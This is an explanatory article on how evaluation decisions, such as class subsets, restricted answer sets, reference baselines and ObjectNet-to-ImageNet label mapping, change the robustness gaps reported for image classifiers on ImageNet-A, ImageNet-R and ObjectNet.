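# How evaluation choices change the robustness gap on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ObjectNet

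## What a robustness gap compares

An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph to one of a fixed list of categories. Researchers judge it by its accuracy on photographs it was not trained on, and for many years those photographs usually came from a collection called ImageNet. Classifiers that are highly accurate on ImageNet lose accuracy on photographs collected in other ways. The loss ranges from about ten percentage points to nearly everything, depending on the classifier and the photographs. Robustness is the ability to stay accurate under such a change, and the loss is called a robustness gap. Its size also depends on several choices the evaluator makes when scoring.

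### ImageNet and its scores

ImageNet holds about 14 million images, sorted under nouns from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy of meanings. Robustness research uses a smaller set, built for an annual competition. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues describe it in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). It has 1,000 classes, with about 1.2 million training images, 50,000 validation images (50 for each class) and 100,000 test images. No class contains another, but some are very similar, such as the 120 breeds of dog. The organisers withheld the test labels, so researchers usually test their models on the validation images instead. Simonyan and Zisserman did so for most of the experiments in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014), and the robustness literature does the same.

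The organisers collected candidate images from search engines and asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, whether each one showed the class in question. Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 test images by hand and found only five wrong labels. But each image has a single label, however many objects it shows, because labelling every object in more than a million images would have cost too much.

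A classifier trained on this set turns an image into 1,000 scores, one per class, usually rescaled to add up to 1. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the highest-scoring class is the correct one. Top-5 accuracy counts an image as correct if its label is among the five highest-scoring classes. The organisers allowed five guesses because a picture labelled "strawberry" may also contain an apple, and an algorithm has no way to determine which of the two the label refers to. Top-5 error became the competition's main measure. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) reports that the winning top-5 error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 2.25% in 2017, when the classification contest ended, compared with about 5% for a trained human. Robustness studies mostly report top-1 accuracy, so a model can still be marked wrong for naming an object that is in the picture but is not the one labelled.

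Most ImageNet classifiers take a small square image, often 224 by 224 pixels, but photographs are seldom small or square. Before any scoring, the standard procedure shrinks the photograph until its shorter side measures 256 pixels and then cuts out the central square of 224. For a picture in the common 4:3 format, this keeps about 57% of the area and discards whatever was near the edges.

### Four shifted test sets

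A shifted test set has labels compatible with ImageNet's but images collected in a different way. Four such sets appear often in the literature, and some depart from ImageNet much more than others.

ImageNetV2 departs least from ImageNet. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested whether years of tuning against the same test images had inflated the scores. They repeated the original collection process as closely as they could, using Flickr photographs from a similar period and giving Mechanical Turk workers the same instructions, and collected 10,000 new images across all 1,000 classes. The classifier with the highest accuracy on the old images, 82.9%, reached 72.2% on the new ones, while the ranking of the classifiers hardly changed.

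ImageNet-A is a set of photographs chosen because a classifier got them wrong. To build it, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019, *Natural Adversarial Examples*) downloaded photographs for 200 ImageNet classes from Flickr, the wildlife site iNaturalist and the search engine DuckDuckGo, and deleted every picture that a ResNet-50, a widely used neural network, classified correctly. They then picked 7,500 clear images by hand from the rest. A newly trained ResNet-50 gets 2.17% of them right, whereas ordinary classifiers usually reach 90% or more on ImageNet's own images of the same classes.

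ImageNet-R tests whether a classifier recognises an object in a drawing, a sculpture or a piece of embroidery. ImageNet's annotators were told to exclude such renditions. For *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks and colleagues (2020) collected 30,000 of them across 200 classes, mostly from Flickr searches such as "lighthouse cartoon". Mechanical Turk workers made a first selection, and graduate students then removed images with wrong or multiple labels.

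For *ObjectNet* (2019), Barbu, Mayo and colleagues paid people to take new photographs of household objects in their own homes. They gave them randomly assigned instructions on the room, the camera angle and the rotation of the object, to break the link between an object and its usual setting. The set has 50,000 images in 313 classes. The paper reports a drop of 40 to 45 points on the 113 classes that overlap with ImageNet.

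### The formula and the decisions inside it

The robustness gap of a classifier is a subtraction:

```
robustness gap = accuracy on the reference set − accuracy on the shifted test set
```

A robustness gap is a model's accuracy on a reference set minus its accuracy on the shifted test set, in percentage points. The reference set contains ordinary ImageNet test images, or a subset of them. For a ResNet-50, the error rates that Hendrycks and colleagues report correspond to 92.1% accuracy on ordinary images of the ImageNet-R classes and 36.1% on the renditions, a gap of 56.0 points.

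The gap can narrow even when a model gets worse on both kinds of images. The same table includes a ResNet-50 with adversarial training, which uses images with small, deliberately harmful pixel changes. Its gap is only 43.5 points, but it is less accurate than the plain network on both renditions (31.4%) and ordinary images (74.9%). The gap narrowed because accuracy fell more on the ordinary images.

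Most of the evaluator's choices enter through the word "accuracy". Written out in full, top-1 accuracy on a set of images S is

```
accuracy(S) = (1/|S|) × Σ over x in S of [ top class of F(x) within A belongs to L(x) ]
```

where |S| is the number of images and the square bracket is worth 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false. F(x) is the image x after resizing and cropping, A is the set of classes among which the evaluator looks for the highest score, and L(x) is the set of classes that count as correct for that image. On ImageNet itself these terms have conventional values: A is all 1,000 classes, L(x) is the one official label, and F is the standard centre crop. On a shifted test set somebody has to choose them, and to choose S and the reference as well. The decisions are these:

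- the class subset, meaning the ImageNet classes whose images enter the average at all;
- the answer set A, which may be all 1,000 classes or only those that occur in the shifted test set;
- the class mapping, a table that gives for each label of another dataset the ImageNet class or classes that count as correct;
- the frame F, which may take in the whole photograph after the standard crop or only the part inside a box round the object;
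- the images kept in S after the makers of the set, or later reviewers, have thrown some out;
- the labels accepted in L(x), either the official one alone or every listed class that is present in the picture;
- the baseline, meaning whatever the evaluator compares the shifted score with.

### One photograph, several marks

Suppose a photograph shows a banana on a kitchen counter, with an orange next to it, a toaster behind it and a spatula at the edge of the picture. The official label is "banana". A classifier's five highest scores are orange 0.38, banana 0.31, toaster 0.08, spatula 0.05 and lemon 0.04, and the other 995 classes share the remaining 0.14. Under the conventional rules, the classifier's answer is "orange", so the photograph counts as an error. Top-5 scoring would count it as correct because "banana" is among the five highest scores.

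Now the evaluator restricts the answer set to the 200 classes of ImageNet-A, which include "banana", "toaster", "spatula" and "lemon" but not "orange". The classifier's scores stay the same, but its highest-scoring class, "orange", is excluded, so its answer becomes "banana", which is right. The 200 classes of ImageNet-R have the same effect because they also include "banana" and leave out "orange".

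Multi-label scoring also makes the answer correct. It accepts any listed class that is present in the image, and there is an orange on the counter, so "orange" counts. This changes how the evaluator scores the same answer, whereas restricting the answer set changed the answer itself.

Mapping classes between two datasets takes no judgment when both use the label "banana". But a dataset with different labels might label the photograph "fruit", and evaluators would then have to choose which ImageNet classes match. One evaluator could match "fruit" only to "banana", because the photographer was asked for a banana, and count the answer "orange" as wrong, while another could match it to every fruit among ImageNet's 1,000 classes and count the same answer as right.

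Changing the frame is different because a new crop produces new scores. If the evaluator draws a box round the banana and passes only that part to the classifier, most of the orange and all of the toaster disappear, and "banana" may well get the highest score. The standard centre crop can have the opposite effect. If the banana had been near the left edge of a wide picture, the crop might have cut it off and left the orange in the middle.

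Two of the decisions can remove the error from the average without making the answer right. The photograph is dropped if "banana" falls outside the class subset, or if reviewers require one class per image, as they did for ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R. ImageNet-A's failure screen could also have removed it. Hendrycks and colleagues discarded an image if one of their ResNet-50s gave the correct class more than 15% confidence, even when the answer was wrong. If the scores above had come from one of those networks, the 0.31 for "banana" would have exceeded that limit.

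The choice of baseline affects how to interpret a model's total score on the shifted set, but not whether its answer for a given photograph is marked correct. An evaluator can compare the shifted score with accuracy on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, or only on those from the matching classes, as *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) did for ObjectNet and ImageNet-A. The baseline could also be human accuracy, or the shifted-set score of ordinary models with the same reference accuracy, which is the comparison behind effective robustness.

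Several of these rules can also apply to the reference set, in which case the gap changes only by the difference between the two gains in accuracy. If multi-label scoring raised accuracy from 50% to 60% on the shifted set and from 90% to 94% on the reference set, the gap would shrink from 40 points to 34. If an evaluator applied the rule only to the shifted set, the gap would shrink by ten points, but four of those ten points would come from scoring the two sets differently.

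### Measurement error or real difficulty

Treating a gap as a weakness of the classifier assumes that the shifted images have correct answers that a better classifier could find. Taori and colleagues make this assumption explicit and use test sets whose labels people have reviewed, so that an ideal classifier would show no substantial gap. Estimates of human accuracy from the datasets' creators give the assumption some support. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that their graduate students get about 90% of ImageNet-A right. Barbu and colleagues give a preliminary figure of around 95% for ObjectNet, based on seven annotators who were asked which objects were present in a scene. That task is less strict than choosing one class from a list, so the 95% is not directly comparable with a top-1 score. Still, people can evidently recognise most of these objects, so labelling errors can explain only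 a small part of the errors of a classifier that scores 2% on ImageNet-A.

Part of a gap may come from the evaluation rather than the classifier. In the kitchen photograph, "orange" correctly described something on the counter, so counting it as an error reflected the label more than the classifier. Accepting that answer seems to correct the evaluation. The crop is harder to judge because its effect depends on the aim. It removes a distraction if the aim was to test whether the classifier can recognize a banana, but it removes part of the task if the aim was to test whether the classifier can pick out the labelled object on a cluttered counter.

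Barbu and colleagues found that keeping only the rooms, angles and rotations on which classifiers do best brings accuracy on ObjectNet most of the way back to the ImageNet level. This clearly isn't a correction, since ObjectNet was built to include awkward rooms and angles. A result from Recht and colleagues is harder to interpret. They could recover the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly by including only the easiest images from their pool of candidates. That selection may match the original test set better, in which case the drop in accuracy was partly an accident of how the images were collected, or it may just hide images on which the classifiers really are weaker. The same doubt applies to each of the seven decisions, because a choice that shrinks the gap may remove either a measurement error or part of the difficulty that the test set was meant to measure.

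## The 200 classes of ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R

ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R each cover 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so measuring a robustness gap requires deciding how to handle the other 800. Papers often describe the solution as evaluating on the subset, which can mean computing the reference accuracy only from ordinary ImageNet images of the same 200 classes, or restricting the classifier's predictions to those classes. An evaluator can do one without the other, and the two choices tend to move the gap in opposite directions.

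### Matching the classes and restricting the answers

A classifier gives an image x a score s(c, x) for each class c. Let y(x) be the image's label, R the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, and R200 the 10,000 of them that belong to the 200 classes. The usual reference accuracy is

```
full accuracy = (1/50,000) × Σ over x in R of [ argmax over all 1,000 classes of s(c, x) = y(x) ]
```

where argmax means the class with the highest score and the bracket counts 1 or 0, as before. Matching the classes changes the images and leaves the answers alone:

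```
class-matched accuracy = (1/10,000) × Σ over x in R200 of [ argmax over all 1,000 classes of s(c, x) = y(x) ]
```

Restricting the answers changes the list from which the classifier picks:

```
restricted accuracy = (1/10,000) × Σ over x in R200 of [ argmax over the 200 classes of s(c, x) = y(x) ]
```

All the shifted images already belong to the 200 classes, so they need no matching. Restricting the answers works the same way on them as on R200.

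Suppose a photograph in ImageNet-A shows a golden retriever, and a classifier assigns a probability of 0.50 to "Labrador retriever", 0.30 to "golden retriever", 0.06 to "German shepherd" and 0.14 to the other 997 classes combined. With all 1,000 classes available, it picks the Labrador and is wrong. ImageNet-A has no Labrador class, so restricting the answers to its 200 classes makes the classifier right. Those classes include German shepherd and hold 0.40 of the original total (0.30 + 0.06 + 0.04 from the remaining classes). Rescaling them to sum to 1 raises "golden retriever" from 0.30 to 0.75. ImageNet-R has classes for both retrievers, so the same scores still give the wrong answer when restricted to its 200 classes.

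Restricting the answers to 200 classes can't lower accuracy, because if the correct class scores highest among all 1,000, it also scores highest among any 200 that include it. Accuracy rises by the share of images for which the top-scoring class lies outside the 200 and the correct class scores highest within them. The classifier got all of those images wrong before the restriction, so a classifier with 90% class-matched accuracy can gain at most 10 points on the reference images, while one with 40% accuracy on the shifted images could in principle gain 60. Restriction therefore usually narrows the gap, but not always, because the correct class may not score highest on the shifted images even among the 200.

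The table shows the four combinations for a hypothetical classifier. On ordinary images, it gets 75% right across all 1,000 classes, 85% on the 200 classes, and 90% on the 200 classes when it can choose only among those 200. On the shifted set, it gets 40% right when choosing among all 1,000 classes and 50% when choosing among the 200.

| Reference images | Answers on reference images | Answers on shifted images | Gap in points |
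|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 classes | 1,000 | 1,000 | 75 − 40 = 35 |
| All 1,000 classes | 1,000 | 200 | 75 − 50 = 25 |
| The 200 classes | 1,000 | 1,000 | 85 − 40 = 45 |
| The 200 classes | 200 | 200 | 90 − 50 = 40 |

The 25-point gap is the hardest to defend, because the classifier chooses among only 200 classes on the shifted images but among all 1,000 on the reference images. Restricting the answers to the 200 classes on the full reference set wouldn't fix this. Four-fifths of those images belong to other classes, so even a perfect classifier would score only 20%. If the reference images come from the same 200 classes as the shifted images, the evaluator can use either answer set, as long as it is the same for both sets of images.

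### How the classes were chosen

For ImageNet-A, Hendrycks and colleagues wanted 200 classes among which any confusion would be a glaring mistake. Mistaking a Persian cat for a candle is much better evidence of a flaw in a classifier than mistaking a Norwich terrier for a Norfolk terrier. They also avoided rare classes such as "snow leopard", things that had changed a lot since 2012 such as "iPod", coarse classes such as "spiral", and classes that often appear in the background such as "valley". They removed classes that overlapped with others, for example keeping "bee" but leaving out "honeycomb", "bee house" and "bee eater". The 200 classes still span most of ImageNet's broad categories.

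Hendrycks and colleagues followed this example for ImageNet-R, partly because they needed classes that people draw, sculpt and embroider. They found renditions of strawberries more easily than renditions of radiators. They also wanted to limit labelling errors. With all 1,000 classes, annotators would have had to tell Norwich terriers from Norfolk terriers in cartoons, which is difficult even in photographs.

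ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R share only 86 classes, so each needs its own reference images and its own list of allowed answers. The lists are easy to confuse because the appendix of *Natural Adversarial Examples* prints two lists of 200 classes under the heading for ImageNet-A. The first is almost certainly the list for ImageNet-R, since it includes "snow leopard", which ImageNet-A was supposed to avoid. The second begins with stingray, goldfinch and junco, as does the list on ImageNet-A's Hugging Face page, *imagenet a*.

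The two class lists differ most visibly in their dog breeds. ImageNet-A includes five of ImageNet's 120 breeds: Chihuahua, golden retriever, Rottweiler, German shepherd and pug. ImageNet-R includes 31, among them similar pairs such as the toy and standard poodles, and the whippet and Italian greyhound. Dogs make up 15.5% of ImageNet-R's classes, compared with 12% of ImageNet's. Both lists leave out the Norwich and Norfolk terriers, but a classifier tested on ImageNet-R still has to tell many similar breeds apart, even when the evaluator restricts its answers to the 200 classes.

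Leaving out near-duplicates makes the reference task easier, by an amount that depends on which answers the classifier can choose from. Suppose a classifier never confuses two very similar terrier breeds with any other class, but picks between the two at random and so labels half of the pictures of each breed correctly. If neither breed is among the 200 classes, these errors disappear from the reference accuracy. If one breed is included, testing only on pictures from the 200 classes leaves its score at 50%, because the classifier can still choose the missing breed. Restricting the answers to the 200 classes as well removes that option and raises the score to 100%.

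### The gap for a ResNet-50

A ResNet-50 illustrates the effect of the reference set. Taori and colleagues report that its accuracy on all 1,000 ImageNet classes is 76%. Its accuracy is 92.1% on ImageNet-200 and 36.1% on ImageNet-R. ImageNet-200 is Hendrycks and colleagues' name for the ordinary ImageNet images of ImageNet-R's classes.

```
reference: all 1,000 classes    76.0 − 36.1 = 39.9 points
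reference: ImageNet-200         92.1 − 36.1 = 56.0 points
```

Matching the classes therefore widens the gap by about 16 points. The smaller gap of 39.9 points is misleading because the 76% includes difficult breeds and overlapping objects that are excluded from ImageNet-R. These harder classes lower the score on ordinary photographs, which hides part of the loss caused by the renditions.

These 16 points are large compared with the differences between training methods. In the comparison by Hendrycks and colleagues, the highest ImageNet-R accuracy belongs to a ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix, two ways of distorting the training images. The combination reduces the gap by 10.8 points, from 56.0 to 45.2. A reader who compared this gap with one for a plain ResNet-50 from another paper, calculated with all 1,000 classes as the reference, would conclude that the training had made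 robustness worse.

With the matched reference, ImageNet-200, the gap differs between models mostly because their ImageNet-R scores differ. The nine models other than the adversarially trained network score between 91.1% and 93.2% on ImageNet-200 and between 36.1% and 46.8% on ImageNet-R.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe ImageNet-200 as ImageNet data restricted to the 200 classes, which specifies the images but not the answers available to the model. The 92.1% and the 36.1% were probably both measured with answers restricted to the 200 classes, because the same group made ImageNet-A using a ResNet-50 limited to 200 of its 1,000 scores, and later authors cite them for the practice. If so, the 76% differs from the 36.1% in both its classes and its answer set, and the 39.9-point gap between them belongs in the second row of the table above. The 16-point difference between the 76% and the 92.1%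 would then combine the effect of easier classes with the gain from fewer answers on the reference images. Separating the two effects would require the ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-200 with all 1,000 answers available.

ImageNet-A gives a similar result. Hendrycks and colleagues give a reference accuracy of 90% or more for its 200 classes, and their ResNet-50 scores 2.17% on ImageNet-A. The gap is therefore about 88 points or more, compared with about 74 points using the 76% figure. The choice matters less here for the overall conclusion, because the classifier fails on nearly every ImageNet-A image either way.

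Dividing the gap by the reference accuracy gives a relative drop, which depends less on the choice of reference set. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) uses this measure for ImageNet-R. For the ResNet-50 figures above, the relative drop is 61% with ImageNet-200 as the reference and about 52.5% with all 1,000 classes. The choice of reference changes the relative drop by about 8 points, compared with 16 for the gap itself, because a higher reference accuracy also increases the denominator.

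### What later studies do

Later studies generally match the reference classes, as Taori and colleagues do for ImageNet-A and ObjectNet. *Validation and Benchmark Results*, from the widely used image-classifier library timm, follows the same principle. It subtracts the score on ImageNet-A or ImageNet-R from accuracy on ordinary images of that dataset's 200 classes, measured in a separate run. For ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-Sketch, which cover all 1,000 classes, it uses the full validation set. Subtracting the ImageNet-R score from the ordinary ImageNet accuracy in timm's main results therefore gives a different gap from the one timm reports.

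In *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts*, Lu, Osband and colleagues (2022) also state explicitly that they restrict the answers. They test whether a small additional network, the epinet, helps a classifier judge its own uncertainty. They cite Hendrycks and colleagues for comparing models on predictions within the 200 classes, and they discard the other 800 raw scores before the softmax, the step that turns scores into probabilities. This gives the same result as discarding 800 probabilities after the softmax and rescaling the rest, as in the golden retriever example. Rescaling changes the confidence but not the top answer.

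This affects how to read their confidence figures. Lu and colleagues find that each model gives its chosen answer an average probability of 34% to 42% on ImageNet-A. With all 1,000 classes in the softmax, the average could be lower, because each of the 200 classes would get a smaller probability, or higher, because a model might choose one of the other 800 and give it a high probability. Their models can still be compared with each other, since all are treated alike, but the percentages are not comparable with confidence figures from a 1,000-class evaluation.

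Zimmerli and colleagues restrict the answers to the same 200 classes on both ImageNet-R and ImageNet-200, as in the last row of the table. Their 36 models were trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images and include several versions of CLIP, which learns from images paired with text and can then choose among written class names. The four CLIP versions they compare in detail lose only 6.3% to 9.5% of their ImageNet-200 accuracy on ImageNet-R, whereas two versions of BEiTv2, an image model trained on ImageNet data, lose 30.8% and 35.2%. Because every model chooses from the same 200 classes, CLIP's smaller loss can't come from an easier set of answers.

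A cartoon of a lighthouse in ImageNet-R has no ordinary photograph of the same lighthouse to compare it with, so matching the classes makes the two sets comparable only on average. Zimmerli and colleagues measured the effect of comparing averages instead of individual images, using 19 kinds of altered ImageNet images for which they had the originals. The relative drop in accuracy was on average 3.09 points smaller than the share of initially correct images that the alteration turned into errors. Some images had gone from wrong to right, which offset some of the new errors in the average, and a robustness gap is a net loss in the same sense.

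An evaluator may also use one answer set because of how the data are packaged. TensorFlow's dataset catalogue numbers ImageNet-R's labels from 0 to 999, as in ImageNet. Someone who loads the images from there and takes the highest of a classifier's 1,000 scores gets a valid accuracy without deciding to allow 1,000 answers. Restricting the answers to the 200 classes requires an additional list of their positions among the 1,000, like the one in Apple's *Source code for data.datasets.classification.imagenet_r*, and a table would report either result as "ImageNet-R accuracy".

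### Averaging over images or over classes

The formulas so far give every image the same weight. An evaluator could instead compute the accuracy for each class and then average the 200 results. If n_c is the number of images in class c, N the total number of images and a_c the accuracy within the class, the two averages are

```
average over images  = Σ over the 200 classes of (n_c / N) × a_c
average over classes = Σ over the 200 classes of (1 / 200) × a_c
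```

The image average and the class average are equal on the reference images, because every class has 50 of them. ImageNet-A's classes vary in size, with an average of 37.5 images. The dragonfly class has 80, so it makes up 1.07% of the image average and 0.5% of the class average. The image average is higher than the class average when a classifier does better on the larger classes, and lower when it does better on the smaller ones. For example, if a test set had just two classes and a classifier got 4 of 80 dragonflies and 10 of 20 umbrellas right, its accuracy would be 14% averaged over images and 27.5% averaged over classes.

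There is a good argument for using the class average on ImageNet-A, because the class sizes are a poor guide to how often people meet these objects. Hendrycks and colleagues started with 81,413 dragonfly photographs from iNaturalist, had 1,452 left after the automatic steps, and picked 80 by hand, noting that they could have picked hundreds more with more time. If every image counts equally, the weight of dragonflies in the score therefore depends largely on how long somebody spent selecting them.

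The argument against averaging accuracy by class is that the result is noisy. A ResNet-50 accuracy of 2.17% corresponds to about 163 correct images out of 7,500, so at least 37 of the 200 classes have no correct images. In a class with ten images, one image classified correctly by chance would raise the class-averaged accuracy by 0.05 points, nearly four times its effect on accuracy averaged over images.

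Accuracy is usually averaged over images, and Zimmerli and colleagues define it this way too. An evaluator who keeps this average can still stop unequal class sizes from affecting the gap by giving the reference classes the same weights n_c / N as the shifted ones. Taori and colleagues mention subsampling ImageNet's classes to match the class distribution of ImageNet-A. Taken literally, this has the same effect, because each class, such as dragonflies, then makes up the same share of both sets.

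### Whether to restrict the answers

Measuring reference accuracy on the same 200 classes as the shifted set is hard to argue against. The shifted set has no images of the other 800 classes, so their difficulty should not affect the estimate of the shift's effect. Restricting the model's predictions to those 200 classes is more contentious.

The main argument for scoring only the 200 classes is that it makes classifiers easier to compare. Classifiers don't all have the same outputs, and limiting them to the same 200 gives them the same task, with the same 0.5% chance of a correct random guess. Hendrycks and colleagues filtered ImageNet-A with two ResNet-50s. One had been fine-tuned on the 200 classes, while the other kept its 1,000 outputs and used only 200 of them. The two had similar accuracy on ordinary images of these classes, so discarding the other 800 scores seems to be a reasonable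 substitute for retraining, at least on such images.

Restricting answers to the 200 classes also suits the way the makers chose those classes. They wanted the remaining errors to be glaring, so they tried to exclude errors like calling a golden retriever a Labrador retriever. If the evaluator allows all 1,000 answers, that error counts as much against the classifier as calling the dog a candle.

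Restricting a classifier's answers to the 200 classes also removes glaring errors between classes that are not near-duplicates. Suppose a classifier mistakes a digital clock for a computer keyboard. ImageNet-A includes the class "digital clock" but neither of ImageNet's two keyboard classes. The classifier therefore cannot answer "keyboard", and if "digital clock" is its next choice, the evaluator counts the image as correct.

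People who use a 1,000-class model don't know in advance that an object belongs to one of these 200 classes, and they see the model's top answer out of all 1,000. The restricted score therefore includes some correct answers that these users would not see. Restriction tends to raise accuracy more on the shifted images than on the ordinary ones, so the restricted gap will usually understate how much accuracy these users lose.

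The effect of restricting answers to the 200 classes depends on the classifier. It can't be large for the older networks on ImageNet-A. Lu and colleagues tested ResNets of up to 200 layers with restricted answers, and accuracy stayed below 10%, with or without an epinet, so competition from the other 800 classes can't be the main reason for the networks' low scores. The effect could be larger on ImageNet-R, where a ResNet-50 gets about a third of the renditions right and restriction could account for a noticeable part of that accuracy.

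The restricted score is therefore more useful for comparing models, while the class-matched score with all 1,000 answers is better for estimating how much accuracy a 1,000-class model will lose in use. An evaluator can easily report both, because a single run of the classifier produces the scores needed to calculate them.

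## Matching ObjectNet's labels to ImageNet's classes

ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R use ImageNet's own classes, so the evaluator only needs to know which 200 each one covers. ObjectNet has its own list of 313 household objects, and some of its labels match an ImageNet class only loosely or match several at once. The evaluator therefore has to map ObjectNet's labels to ImageNet's classes before scoring, and decide how to handle imperfect matches.

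### How workers took the photographs

Barbu and colleagues started with 420 common household objects. They dropped 55 for reasons such as being hard to move, unsafe or confusing (workers could not agree on what an armband is), and another 52 for being too rare, which left 313.

Each worker on Mechanical Turk chose an object they owned from a short list. Their phone then showed an animated box turning into the required position and overlaid it on the camera view so the worker could line up the object. The instructions specified one of four rooms (kitchen, living room, bedroom or washroom), one of three camera angles (from above, from the side or at 45 degrees) and one of 50 rotations. Workers could match the rotation to within about 20 degrees. Barbu and colleagues kept 50,000 of the 95,824 pictures that 5,982 workers sent in. They often rejected pictures because the worker didn't have the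 object and had photographed a screen instead.

Workers saw no example photographs, only a description of one to four words, with rough sketches added for forks and spoons. This avoided steering them towards typical-looking objects, but they also interpreted each label in its everyday sense. Someone asked for a "bench" at home might photograph a piano bench, whereas ImageNet's class is "park bench".

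An ImageNet classifier can't predict "fork", "scissors" or "toothbrush" because none of these is among its 1,000 classes. Barbu and colleagues found ImageNet counterparts for 113 of ObjectNet's 313 labels. Ali Borji re-examined the dataset in *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) and counted 18,574 photographs with these 113 labels, 37% of the total, with 55 to 284 per label. The other 200 labels are useful only for testing models that researchers have retrained or that accept written class names.

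### The original result

Barbu and colleagues tested six networks trained on ImageNet: AlexNet (2012), VGG-19 (2014), ResNet-152 (2016), Inception-v4 (2017), and NASNet-A and PNASNet-5L (both 2018). Newer networks did better on both ImageNet and ObjectNet, but their top-1 and top-5 accuracy was still 40 to 45 points lower on ObjectNet. ResNet-152 reached 29% top-1 accuracy on ObjectNet.

The paper describes the drop as "40-45%", which probably means percentage points. ResNet-152 would then have scored 69% to 74% on ordinary images of the same classes. If the figure were a relative loss, the network would have scored only 48% to 53% on those images, which is far too low for ResNet-152.

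The original comparison took its reference accuracy from only the ImageNet classes that overlap with ObjectNet. Barbu and colleagues found these classes only slightly harder than the average ImageNet class, so using all 1,000 classes as the reference would make the gap slightly larger. With ImageNet-R, whose 200 classes are easier than average, using all 1,000 makes the gap smaller.

The evidence for what causes the drop is weaker than the evidence for the drop itself. Barbu and colleagues sorted the rooms by accuracy for each label, averaged over labels, and found a difference of about 15 points for ResNet-152 between the best and worst rooms. They argue that a robust classifier would show little difference, but sorting creates a difference even when the room has no effect. With about 160 photographs per label, each room has about 40, and a classifier that was 29% accurate in every room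 would show a difference of nearly 15 points by chance. The difference due to chance would be smaller for labels that the classifier nearly always gets right or wrong, so the rooms may well have some effect, but the 15-point difference overstates it. Chance also contributes to the finding that accuracy mostly recovers when only the best settings are kept.

### From 113 labels to 125 classes

*ObjectNet Reanalysis and Annotations* (2020), a GitHub repository, contains Borji's code and a file that maps ObjectNet labels to ImageNet classes. The file has 113 entries, which cover 125 ImageNet classes. 104 of the labels map to a single class, and the other nine map to two or three: alarm clock, bicycle, chair, helmet, pen, skirt, still camera, tie and wheel.

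Many entries are exact, such as "banana" or "toaster". Others leave some or all of the photographs without a correct class:

| ObjectNet label | Accepted ImageNet classes | Object with no exact match |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | barber chair, folding chair, rocking chair | an ordinary kitchen chair |
| Watch | digital watch | a wristwatch with hands |
| Stuffed animal | teddy bear | a stuffed rabbit |
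| Winter glove | mitten | a glove with fingers |
| Pop can | pop bottle | any can |
| Coffee/French press | espresso maker | any French press |

A loose match can make the score too low or too high. It can lower the score because a classifier shown a kitchen chair has no correct class to choose, and is marked wrong unless it names one of the three special kinds of chair. The score can also be too high, since a classifier that calls a can a "pop bottle" is marked right even though the answer is false.

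Poor matches between labels and classes don't explain all of the lowest scores, because some of the labels with low scores match an ImageNet class exactly. ResNet-152 gets less than 5% of French presses right, and "espresso maker" is a poor match for them. But it also gets less than 5% of pitchers and plates right, and both have an exact counterpart in ImageNet. Results are similarly mixed in a partial run of AlexNet in Borji's GitHub repository, on photographs cropped to the object. AlexNet got none of 132 benches right, only 2.3% of bread loaves, which the file maps to "French loaf", and only 1.7% of candles, although "candle" is an exact match.

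A rough calculation suggests that poor matches could account for several points of the drop, but not for most of it. If ten of the 113 labels had no valid counterpart and ResNet-152 scored zero on all of them, removing them would raise its accuracy from 29% to about 32%. Removing twenty such labels would raise it to about 35%. Both figures assume that every label has the same number of photographs.

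### Combining the scores of several classes

When a label has several ImageNet classes, the evaluator also needs a rule for combining them. Let p(c, x) be the probability that the classifier assigns to class c for photograph x, and M(k) the set of ImageNet classes that the mapping lists for label k. Three rules are possible:

```
any match:  correct if the class with the highest p(c, x) belongs to M(k)
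maximum:    score of label k = max over c in M(k) of p(c, x)
sum:        score of label k = Σ over c in M(k) of p(c, x)
```

With either the maximum or the sum, the classifier's answer is the label with the highest combined score. An evaluation can either keep classes outside the mapping as separate possible answers or leave them out.

The entry for "Alarm clock" accepts "analog clock" and "digital clock" but leaves out another ImageNet class, "wall clock". Suppose a worker photographs a round alarm clock with hands, and a classifier assigns 0.30 to "wall clock", 0.24 to "analog clock", 0.16 to "digital clock" and less than 0.10 to every other class.

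| Rule | All 1,000 classes compete | Only the 125 mapped classes compete |
|---|---|---|
| Any match | "wall clock" wins with 0.30: wrong | "analog clock" wins: right |
| Maximum | "wall clock" wins, 0.30 to 0.24: wrong | "alarm clock" wins: right |
| Sum | "alarm clock" wins, 0.40 to 0.30: right | "alarm clock" wins: right |

The any-match and maximum rules give the same top-1 accuracy as long as no ImageNet class belongs to two labels, because the label with the highest maximum is the one that contains the highest-scoring class. They can differ on top-5 accuracy, because "analog clock" and "digital clock" take up two of the five places under the any-match rule, whereas they share one under the maximum rule.

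The sum has a good theoretical justification if the classes exclude each other and the probabilities are reliable, because the probability that an object is a pen is then the sum of the probabilities that it is a ballpoint, a quill or a fountain pen. But the sum favors labels with several classes. If a classifier assigned an image of a watch 0.35 for "digital watch", 0.20 for "analog clock" and 0.18 for "digital clock", the sum would give "alarm clock" 0.38 and count the answer as wrong, while any match would count it as right.

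*Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition* (2025) uses any match, which counts a prediction as correct if it belongs to the ObjectNet photograph's set of correct ImageNet classes. Borji's code uses the same rule and allows predictions from all 1,000 classes, so a prediction outside the 125 is an error. Barbu and colleagues do not say in their paper how they combined classes or whether they limited predictions to the 125.

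Small programming details can change which predictions count as correct. One notebook in Borji's repository accepts a prediction if the name of the predicted class appears anywhere in the text of the mapping entry. It therefore also accepts "cup" for a measuring cup and "plate" for a plate rack, because the longer names contain the shorter ones. The notebook averages accuracy over labels, whereas *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition* averages over images.

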